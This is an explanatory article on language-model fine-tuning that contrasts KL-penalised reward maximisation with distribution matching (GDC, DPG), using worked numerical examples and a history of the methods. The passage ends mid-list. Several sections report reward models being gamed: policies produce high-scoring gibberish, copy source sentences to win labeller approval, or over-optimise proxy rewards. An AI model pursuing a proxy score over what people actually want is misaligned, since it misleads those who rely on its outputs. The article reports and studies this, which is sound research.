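# Reward maximisation with a KL penalty versus distribution matching in language model fine-tuning

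## Language models as distributions, and how their change is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to steer the model toward behaviour they want, such as polite replies, correct answers or code that runs. One family of methods, reward maximisation with a KL penalty, scores each text the model produces and trains the model to raise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The other family, distribution matching, starts from a description of the full range of output developers want, including how often each kind of text should appear, and trains the model to match it.

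### Probabilities over whole texts

Both families treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define it as a distribution over all finite strings that a fixed set of symbols can form. In practice the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are infinitely many such strings, and no model stores a list of them. A model computes the probability of the next token given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps, including the final step of stopping:

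π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(end | x)

When there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it. Fine-tuning changes the factors, and with them the probability of every text. The probabilities still sum to one, so if one text becomes more likely, others must become less likely. The base model, a(x), is the frozen model that training starts from. The model being trained is called the policy, π(x), a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores.

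The running example is a question with three possible answers, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. A is wrong, while B and C are both correct, like two different proofs of the same theorem. An automatic checker gives a reward r(x) of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, so the base model's average reward is 0.30.

Fine-tuning might produce, for example, a two-answer policy or a B-only policy. The two-answer policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, dropping the wrong answer and keeping B and C in the base model's ratio of nine to one. The B-only policy gives them probabilities of 0, 1 and 0. Both policies earn an average reward of exactly 1, as does every other mixture of B and C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the general point that, with a right-or-wrong checker and at least two correct outputs,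 infinitely many distributions reach the maximum average reward, so average reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

A reward scores a single text, but variety is a property of the model's outputs as a whole. Reading answer B alone doesn't show whether the model ever produces answer C. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives a plainer example, in which a developer wants half of all generated texts to mention a woman. Each text either mentions a woman or doesn't, so a fixed score for each text cannot express the target of one half.

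### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x)

Entropy is zero when one text has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly over many texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence compares two distributions. For the policy and the base model it is

KL(π‖a) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / a(x)]

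The KL divergence of the policy from the base model is the average, over texts drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the policy and its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Texts that the policy never produces contribute nothing, but the divergence is infinite if the policy can produce a text that the base model never would.

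| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.708 | 0 |
| Two-answer policy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.325 | 1.204 |
| B-only policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.309 |

The two-answer policy, which removes only the wrong answer, is 1.20 nats from the base model, because both of its answers are 3.33 times as likely as before and the natural logarithm of 3.33 is 1.20. Dymetman proves that restricting the base model to correct answers gives the smallest KL(π‖a) of any fully correct policy. The B-only policy, which also removes a correct answer, is 1.31 nats from the base model, only 0.105 nats further.

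Why so little? An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out as a lemma explains it:

−KL(π‖a) = H(π) + Σ π(x) log a(x)

A policy stays close to the base model, as measured by KL divergence, by having high entropy and producing texts that are likely under the base model. Dropping C lowers the policy's entropy by 0.325 nats, which increases the divergence. Because C was a rare answer, the texts the policy still produces are more likely on average under the base model, and this offsets 0.220 nats of the increase, leaving a net rise of 0.105 nats. Losing a rare correct answer therefore adds little to the divergence, and the amount depends on that answer's share of the correct answers, which for C is one tenth.

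### From three answers to long texts

For real models nobody can carry out the sum over all texts. Because the probability of a text is a product over tokens, though, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence splits up in the same way:

KL(π‖a) = average, over texts x drawn from π, of Σₜ log [π(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / a(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)]

The per-token contributions to the KL add up over the text. If the policy differs from the base model by 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 10 nats, so interpreting a KL figure requires knowing how long the texts are. For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates that drawing 1,000 answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score amounts to a KL of about 6 nats from that model. Keeping the best of 60,000 amounts to about 10 nats.

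The usual estimate of the KL divergence averages the log ratios of texts sampled from the policy. It is unbiased, but Amini and colleagues stress that it is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the three-answer example, a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the base model, but a sample containing only answer A gives an estimate of log(0.5/0.7), or −0.34. Amini and colleagues replace the log ratio of each sampled token with an exact average over all the tokens that could have come at that position. This keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance.

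### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, while forward KL averages over samples from the other distribution, so the two can have very different values. Suppose the target distribution p, which a perfectly successful training run would produce, is the two-answer policy, but training ends at the B-only policy.

- Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), is log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The policy only ever produces B, and B is nearly as likely under the target.
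- Forward KL, KL(p‖π), is infinite. One sample in ten from the target is C, to which the policy gives no probability at all.

Exact zeros are an idealisation, since the usual neural language models give every text some probability, however small. Even without exact zeros, forward KL keeps growing as the probability of a wanted answer approaches zero, while reverse KL levels off. If the policy produces C one time in a hundred and B otherwise, forward KL is 0.14 nats and reverse KL is 0.07. If it produces C one time in a million, forward KL rises to 1.06, while reverse KL rises only to 0.105.

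Reverse KL is infinite whenever the policy can produce a text that the target rules out. If the policy keeps B and C in the right ratio but produces the wrong answer A once in a thousand attempts, forward KL from the target is only 0.001 nats, while reverse KL is infinite. Dymetman concludes that nobody can train an ordinary language model by minimising reverse KL to a target that forbids some outputs outright, since the model will always give those outputs a little probability.

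Because of these properties, reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability. Forward KL also has the practical drawback of requiring samples from the target, whereas samples from the policy are always available. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes sampling from the target as intractable.

The labels are misleading unless the second distribution is also named. Forward KL from the base model, KL(a‖π), is infinite for both policies in the example, because neither ever produces the wrong answer A, which the base model favours. It penalises the loss of A just as heavily as forward KL from the target penalises the loss of C. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions as penalties against the starting model in mathematical training and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests the likely reason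 is that forward KL kept entropy higher than the task could use. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that intuitions about mode-seeking and mode-covering need not hold when KL is a penalty added to a reward.

### Four kinds of failure

Writers on fine-tuning often run together four things that can go wrong, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

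Degeneration is a fault that readers can see in an individual text, which scores well but is incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes it as poor examples that raise the average reward but lack coherence and fluency. For example, a model rewarded only for avoiding toxic language might end up producing one meaningless, inoffensive string.

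Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few texts although many would be acceptable. It is a fault in the set of outputs, and each individual text may still be excellent. The B-only policy is a pure case. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how this goes unnoticed in training, because reward improves, KL stabilises, individual outputs score highly, and only a measurement across many outputs would show the loss of variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a better reward would not fix it, since even if the reward were perfect and one text were truly the best, people would not want a model that generates only that text. They concede that one might care only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but add that a full distribution still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty.

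Two simple statistics help to tell these faults apart. Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, measures repetition across samples. It scores each generated text for word sequences that overlap with the others and averages the scores, so a higher value means less variety. Distinct-n, as Khalifa and colleagues use it, measures repetition within a sample. It divides the number of different n-word sequences by the length of the text, so a lower value means more repetition. Neither is a complete test. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites reports that Self-BLEU is weak at detecting mode collapse. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced distinct-n as a count over all of a system's responses pooled together, so its figures are not comparable with those computed within each text. The conversation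 system in that study, trained without any reward, gave one of four stock replies, among them "I don't know", 32% of the time on film dialogue. A within-text count would reveal little of this repetition, because each reply is good English on its own.

Developers rarely have the score they care about, the gold reward, so they train on an imperfect substitute, the proxy reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues observed that the gold reward typically improves at first and later declines, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same pattern. A model that has learned to write varied, fluent and flattering wrong answers may be over-optimised without having degenerated or collapsed. In the three-answer example, the checker is exact, so the proxy and gold rewards are the same and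 over-optimisation cannot occur, but the B-only policy has still lost C.

Drift is any movement of the policy away from the base model, whether or not that movement was rewarded. Training is meant to cause some drift, and the two-answer policy improved by drifting 1.20 nats. The worry is that training may also change other behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that the KL divergence between the tuned and base models, measured on the new task, determines how much the tuned model forgets of its earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker connection. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting proxy or gold reward, and that a very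 small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

### The two objectives

KL-penalised reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty:

maximise E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a), with x drawn from π

The penalty coefficient β sets how heavily divergence from the base model counts against reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. Developers usually optimise this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

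Distribution matching first fixes the target distribution p, often as an energy-based model, which gives texts relative weights without making them sum to one. It then reduces a divergence between target and policy. In its early form that was forward KL:

minimise KL(p‖π)

In the three-answer example, both objectives favour the two-answer policy over the B-only policy, but by very different margins. The two policies earn equal reward, but the B-only policy scores 0.105β lower on the penalised objective, which is about 0.01 when β is 0.1 and about 0.0001 when β is 0.001. Under distribution matching with forward KL and the two-answer policy as the target, the B-only policy's divergence is infinite. Part of this difference comes from the direction of the divergence, since with reverse KL it would be only 0.105 nats.

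## A KL penalty is added to reward training, 2016 to 2022

Early reward training for text had no KL penalty. In machine translation the reward was usually BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and in summarisation it was ROUGE, a similar measure. Dialogue researchers designed their own rewards, including one for remarks that are easy to answer. Each system started from a network already trained on human text, and nothing in the reward training kept it close to that starting point. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) objected in *Sequence Tutor* that such training overwrites what the network learned from data, which matters whenever the reward leaves out something people want.

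Rewards usually left something out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2017 conclusion by Paulus and colleagues that optimising a single score such as ROUGE can make a summarisation model worse. Two experiments from 2019 show how much worse a model can get. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on a mixture of rewards, including rewards for asking questions and for drawing long, cheerful responses from users. Without a penalty, the chatbot degenerated. It asked a question in every turn and always ran to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a language model for story continuations that a classifier of Amazon reviews would rate as positive. Without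 a penalty, this model also degenerated, and it collapsed onto one output, continuing three unrelated stories with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score corresponded to 99.97% positive.

### Why the policy gradient does not protect fluency

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm for raising average reward. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters raises the average fastest. The average reward is Σ π(x) r(x). The reward of a given text doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

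∇E[r(x)] = Σ r(x) ∇π(x)

Because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x)/π(x), the product π(x) ∇log π(x) can replace ∇π(x):

∇E[r(x)] = Σ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x) = E[r(x) ∇log π(x)], with x drawn from π

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, which a developer can estimate. The algorithm samples some texts, scores them, and shifts the parameters to make each text more likely in proportion to its reward. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that texts with below-average scores become less likely. This reduces the noise in the estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log π(x) zero.

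This formula does not include the base model's probability a(x). The base model only supplies the starting parameters, so a fluent text and a nonsensical one count equally if their rewards are equal. The model stays fluent only if the reward favours fluency or if training happens not to damage it. Korbak and colleagues note that several groups tried to write extra rewards for fluency by hand, and that a complete reward is very hard to write.

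Nothing preserves the variety of the model's answers either. In the three-answer example, suppose the model has one adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The expected gradient for each score is then π(x)(r(x) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. At the start this is −0.21 for the wrong answer A, 0.189 for B and 0.021 for C. B and C are equally correct, but B's score rises nine times as fast because the model produces B nine times as often. Training therefore widens the gap between them, even though their rewards are equal.

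### From control theory to melodies and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues took their remedy from KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012) had developed. In KL control an agent maximises its reward while paying for any deviation from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* uses a frozen copy of the pretrained network as that prior policy and maximises

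E[r(x)]/c − KL(π‖a)

Multiplying this by c gives the penalised objective of the previous section, with c in place of β. Related algorithms already penalised the policy's distance from its previous version or from a uniform distribution over actions. Jaques and colleagues instead penalised its distance from a model trained on data, to preserve what that model had learned from the data.

Their main test was on melodies. The network had a single recurrent layer of 100 units, tiny by later standards, and was trained on tunes from 30,000 songs. Its worst fault was repeating notes. The reward came from hand-written rules of composition, and c was 0.5. Reward training cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63.3% to almost zero, and raters preferred the melodies of all three penalised variants to those of the original network. The researchers also trained a version on the rules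 alone. The original network gave that version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would give notes picked at random from the 38 available actions.

One variant dropped the entropy part of the penalty during training and kept only the average of log a(x). Raters found no significant difference between its melodies and those of the best variant that kept both parts. This suggests that pleasant melodies depended mainly on staying likely under the original network. Each note was still sampled at random, so the result is little evidence about whether entropy matters for variety.

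A second test, with c at 2.85, used a similar network to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The share of valid formulas rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but average drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the tuned network tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The researchers explained that these molecules scored well on the other parts of the reward, and that carbon was already very likely under the original network. A KL penalty does little to prevent a shortcut that the base model is already likely to take.

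The penalty served a different purpose in the 2019 chatbot work. The model learned from a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. The algorithm, a form of Q-learning, estimates the future reward of each possible next word and tends to overestimate it for words with little evidence in the record. The penalty kept training close to the pretrained model, and so to the kind of language for which there was evidence. Ninety crowd workers talked with the chatbots and rated them from one to seven on five qualities. The version without a penalty scored 11.9 in total, while the three penalised versions scored between 14.0 and 14.7. On fluency, the best penalised version scored 3.73, against 2.36 without the penalty.

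Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the tuned chatbots drew more favourable reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but no better quality ratings. The penalty had prevented most of the damage that reward training did to the chatbot, but the results did not establish whether the training was worth doing.

### GPT-2 and human preferences

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, brought the penalty to a large pretrained language model, the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked people to choose the best of four outputs, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and trained the policy on a modified reward:

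R(x) = r(x) − β log[π(x)/a(x)]

The average of R(x) over the policy's samples equals the penalised objective. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range of texts where the reward model's scores are valid. For story continuation, it was also part of the task, since the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

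They found that an entropy bonus was not enough by itself. The policy wrote more varied gibberish, with runs such as "Love this ride instantly", and earned the same near-perfect score from the sentiment classifier. The added variety did not make up for the lack of closeness to the base model, which agrees with the melody result.

A rough calculation shows how the penalty can outweigh the reward for gibberish. The continuations were 24 tokens long, and the gibberish received a reward of about 8. Suppose the base model gives each token of such a string a probability of one in a hundred. A policy that always produced the string would have a KL divergence of about 110 nats from the base model. With a β of 0.1, the penalty would be 11, which is more than the reward. With a β of 0.03, it would be only 3.3, leaving a net score of about 4.7. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale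 of the reward, and Ziegler and colleagues normalised their learned reward models to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's outputs.

After tuning with the penalty on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the base model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The researchers held the KL divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token.

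Summarisation went less well. β was 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for posts from Reddit, a discussion site. After the model was trained on 60,000 labels, labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers treated these suspiciously high figures as a warning. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, and taking the first three sentences of the source did slightly better still. The model learned to copy because labellers rewarded it. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. The KL penalty did little to reduce copying because the output was fluent and the base model already copied occasionally.

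### One training step

One step of this training, in the form that became usual, runs as follows.

1. The policy receives a prompt and samples a text.
2. The reward model gives one score to the whole text.
3. The base model computes the probability it would have given to each token, and the training program subtracts β log(π/a) at that token. The final token also receives the score.
4. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward was still to come at each point. The difference between this estimate and what followed is the advantage of the chosen token.
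5. PPO changes the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Here is an invented three-token text with a score of 1 and a β of 0.1.

| Token | Policy probability | Base model probability | log(π/a) | Reward at this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.069 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.099 | 0.890 |

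The total is 0.85. Token 2 earns a small bonus, because the policy finds it less likely than the base model does.

REINFORCE was derived for a fixed reward, but the modified reward R(x) contains π(x) and so changes with the policy. Korbak and colleagues show that the algorithm still works with R(x) in place of r(x), because differentiating R(x) adds only one term to the gradient, −β times the average of ∇log π(x), and that average is zero.

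PPO has a limit of its own on how far the policy moves, which is easy to confuse with the penalty. It uses the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. For an advantage A, it maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that this removes the incentive to push the ratio out of the range. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the purpose is to restrict how much the policy can change in a single update. The base model plays no part. After each round of sampling, the limit applies to the newest policy, so small changes can add up without bound. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability rose by 20% in each of twenty rounds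 would end up 38 times as likely as at the start. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies with PPO, and clipping did not save the unpenalised one from writing gibberish.

A fixed β doesn't fix the distance from the base model either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each measurement:

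e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats the error is −0.1, and β falls by 1%. No adjustment exceeds 2%, so β needs at least 35 consecutive increases to double. The developer sets the target divergence and the controller adjusts β to keep the policy near it, so β no longer represents how much reward a nat of divergence is worth.

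### A reversed sign

In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, R(x). This alone would usually produce incoherent text, because negating all of R(x) also negates the KL penalty and so rewards the policy for moving away from the base model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty inside R(x), so the two reversals cancelled for the penalty. As a result, the policy minimised the human score while still being penalised for departing from natural language.

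Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and they kept supplying new labels throughout training. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

This was an accident without measurements, but it is useful to compare with the run that had no penalty. That run used the correct sentiment reward and produced gibberish, while the accidental run used a reversed reward with a penalty and produced fluent text of the worst kind. The penalty kept the language natural whichever way the reward pushed, but it did not affect the direction.

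### Larger models and the pretraining mix

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They mostly changed how they gathered labels, collecting comparisons in large batches and staying in close touch with the labellers. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The penalty kept its form, but it now measured distance from a competent summariser, a frozen model already trained on human-written summaries.

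Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. People preferred the reward-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the reward-trained models by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The comparison didn't isolate the penalty's contribution, so the figures support the training method as a whole.

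Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests from users of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, called InstructGPT, first on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and then with PPO on a learned reward. Korbak and colleagues count InstructGPT among the systems that use a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

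Reward training also lowered the models' scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes the PPO updates with updates that raise the log probability of texts from the pretraining data. It greatly reduced the drop without lowering the labellers' preference for the models.

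The pretraining mix acts on texts that the KL penalty hardly affects, because the penalty is averaged over the policy's responses to the training prompts and so does not cover skills those prompts never call for. Raising the log probability of pretraining texts is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence from the pretraining data to the policy, because the two differ only in sign and by a constant. InstructGPT's training thus combined a reverse KL from the base model with a forward KL from the original data, although the mix was added because test scores had fallen, not because of an argument about divergences.

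By 2022 several other groups had adopted the penalty, mostly as a practical safeguard. Its form came from KL control. Ziegler and colleagues followed Jaques and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues cited the same source. The reasons they gave, such as coherence, variety and the reliability of the reward model, explain why a policy should stay near the base model, but not why reverse KL should be the measure of distance. Korbak and colleagues described β as a setting "without a clear meaning". Ziegler and colleagues had written down the distribution that the penalised objective favours, but only in passing and without a derivation.

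## The desired distribution is written down first, 2019 to 2021

A developer who trains with a reward and a KL penalty chooses β and learns only afterwards what mixture of texts the policy produces. While OpenAI was applying that method to GPT-2, a group at Naver Labs Europe first wrote down the mixture they wanted and then trained a model to produce it.

The group's first aim was to learn from small datasets. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, multiplied an ordinary language model by a factor that depends on features of the whole text:

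P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the text. For example, a feature might be 1 if the text contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. λ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and λ·φ(x) is the weighted sum of the features. A positive weight makes texts with that feature more likely than they were under a(x).

P(x) is an energy-based model, so its values need not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

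p(x) = P(x)/Z, with Z = Σ P(x)

In the three-answer example, an energy-based model that keeps only correct answers gives A, B and C the values 0, 0.27 and 0.03. These sum to Z = 0.30, and dividing each by Z gives 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of the two-answer policy.

A developer can compute P(x) for any real text, but Z is a sum over all texts, and an energy-based model has no token-by-token rule for writing new ones. The same three researchers took up this problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019). They wanted to train an ordinary language model to produce texts in proportion to P(x). They pointed out that using P(x) as a reward would fail, because maximising its average tends to concentrate all the probability on a few sequences. In the three-answer example, the B-only policy has a higher average P(x) (0.27) than the two-answer policy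 (0.246), so reward maximisation would drop C even though P(x) gives it a positive score.

### Constraints on each text and on the whole output

Khalifa and colleagues, at the same laboratory, used energy-based models to steer a pretrained language model. In their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), the developer chooses some features and states what average each should have over the model's output. Such an average is called a moment, and the requirement is a moment constraint. Suppose φ₁(x) is 1 when a text is about sport and φ₂(x) is 1 when it mentions a woman. The developer might require

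E[φ₁(x)] = 1 and E[φ₂(x)] = 0.5

The requirement about sport is a pointwise constraint. An average of zeros and ones can equal 1 only if every text scores 1, so a checker can enforce the requirement one text at a time. The requirement about women is a distributional constraint, which no single text can meet or break.

A short calculation shows why a reward for single texts can't express the second requirement. Let a text that mentions a woman earn u and any other text earn v, and let s be the share of texts that mention a woman. The average reward is

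v + s(u − v)

The average score is a straight line in s, highest at s = 1 if u is larger, highest at s = 0 if v is larger, and flat if they are equal. No choice of u and v therefore makes s = 1/2 the only best share. Finer scores don't help, because if the top-scoring texts include both kinds, every mix of those texts has the same average score.

A model trained with a KL penalty could mention women in half of its outputs if the bonus for mentioning a woman were exactly the right size. The developer would have to calculate that size from how often the base model already mentions women, and this calculation is the first step of GDC. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls distribution matching strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL-penalised training that OpenAI used.

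### The closest distribution that meets the constraints

Many distributions would satisfy the constraints, including some that repeat two sentences for ever. GDC chooses the one closest to the base model a, meaning the distribution c with the smallest KL(c‖a). The KL penalty uses the same direction of divergence. If a(x) gave every text equal probability, GDC's choice would follow the maximum entropy principle that Jaynes proposed in 1957.

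Khalifa and colleagues take the solution from a theorem of Csiszár and Shields (2004). When finite weights can satisfy the constraints, the proof is short. Suppose that for some λ the distribution p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))/Z meets the constraints. Then for every text

log[p(x)/a(x)] = λ·φ(x) − log Z

Let c be any distribution that meets the same constraints. The features have the same averages under c as under p, so the right-hand side does too, and under p its average is KL(p‖a). Splitting log(c/a) into log(c/p) plus log(p/a) and averaging over texts from c gives

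KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

This is called the Pythagorean identity because it resembles the rule for the sides of a right-angled triangle. KL(c‖p) is positive unless c equals p, so p is closer to the base model than any other distribution that meets the constraints.

For a yes-or-no filter b(x), which is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, the exponential form only approaches the answer as λ grows without limit. The exact solution is simpler:

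P(x) = a(x) b(x)

It deletes the unacceptable texts and leaves the others in their original proportions. Every text that remains has a log ratio of −log Z, so the same argument applies, and the target's distance from the base model is −log Z. In the three-answer example, Z is 0.30 and the distance is 1.204 nats. With the B-only policy as c, the identity relates three distances from the first section:

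1.309 = 0.105 + 1.204

A target that satisfies a distributional constraint can be much closer to the base model. Khalifa and colleagues worked with a model that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women. To raise that share to 50%, GDC multiplies the base model's probability a(x) of each biography of a woman by about 12.5 (λ = 2.53). After division by Z, each of those biographies is 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. Within each group, the biographies keep their relative probabilities. The target is 0.65 nats from the base model.

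*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) applies the same principle to large sets of learned features instead of a few chosen by hand.

### Finding the weights

GDC finds λ by self-normalised importance sampling, a way of estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another. It samples N texts from the base model and gives text number j the weight wⱼ = exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)). The estimated average of each feature under the target is then

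μ̂(λ) = Σ wⱼ φ(xⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

The unknown Z cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose 740 of 10,000 sampled biographies are about women. The estimate is 740e^λ/(740e^λ + 9,260), which equals one half when e^λ is about 12.5. With several constraints, the program adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent until the estimated averages approach the required ones. This requires no new texts, because changing λ only reweights the existing sample.

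Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples for this step and stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single constraint, that tolerance allows an error of 0.1, so a request for 50% women could yield a target with only 40%.

### Training the policy

The formula defines the target distribution, but the developer still needs a model that can generate text. For a yes-or-no filter, one could sample from the base model and discard the failures, but this takes more computation as acceptable texts become rarer. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) develops a version of this idea that trades some accuracy for speed. GDC instead trains a new policy with distributional policy gradient (DPG), the algorithm Parshakova and colleagues had introduced.

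DPG minimises forward KL from the target, KL(p‖π). The policy's parameters affect only one part of this divergence, the average of −log π(x) over texts from the target, so the direction of improvement is

Σ p(x) ∇log π(x)

This is ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from p. Nobody can draw those texts directly, but the sum can also run over samples from another model, the proposal q, provided that each text carries a weight to correct for the difference:

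Σ p(x) ∇log π(x) = (1/Z) E[(P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x)], with x drawn from q

Z is a constant here, so it only rescales each step. DPG can therefore ignore it and use P(x), which is easy to compute.

Forward KL suits this purpose because its gradient needs only samples from q and values of P(x), both of which are available. As the first section showed, it also heavily penalises losing a wanted text and stays finite when the target gives some texts zero probability.

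The DPG formula looks like REINFORCE with P(x)/q(x) as the reward, and the two can coincide at the start of training. When q is the base model and P(x) is a(x)b(x), the weight P(x)/q(x) equals b(x). In the three-answer example, with one adjustable score per answer, DPG initially pushes the scores for A, B and C in the same direction as REINFORCE.

The REINFORCE and DPG updates diverge as training goes on. The expected DPG update for each score is proportional to p(x) − π(x), whichever proposal supplies the samples. Suppose the policy has reached probabilities of 0, 0.95 and 0.05 for A, B and C. Every answer it now produces is correct, so the expected REINFORCE update is zero. DPG lowers the score for B and raises the score for C until the ratio returns to nine to one.

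Parshakova and colleagues first tried sampling from the policy itself and found that training had difficulty converging, probably in part because the sampling distribution kept changing. They then kept q fixed for long stretches, replacing it with the policy only when the policy predicted held-out data better. Khalifa and colleagues had no such data, so their version, KL-adaptive DPG, compares the two models' distances from the target:

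1. The policy and the proposal both start as copies of the base model.
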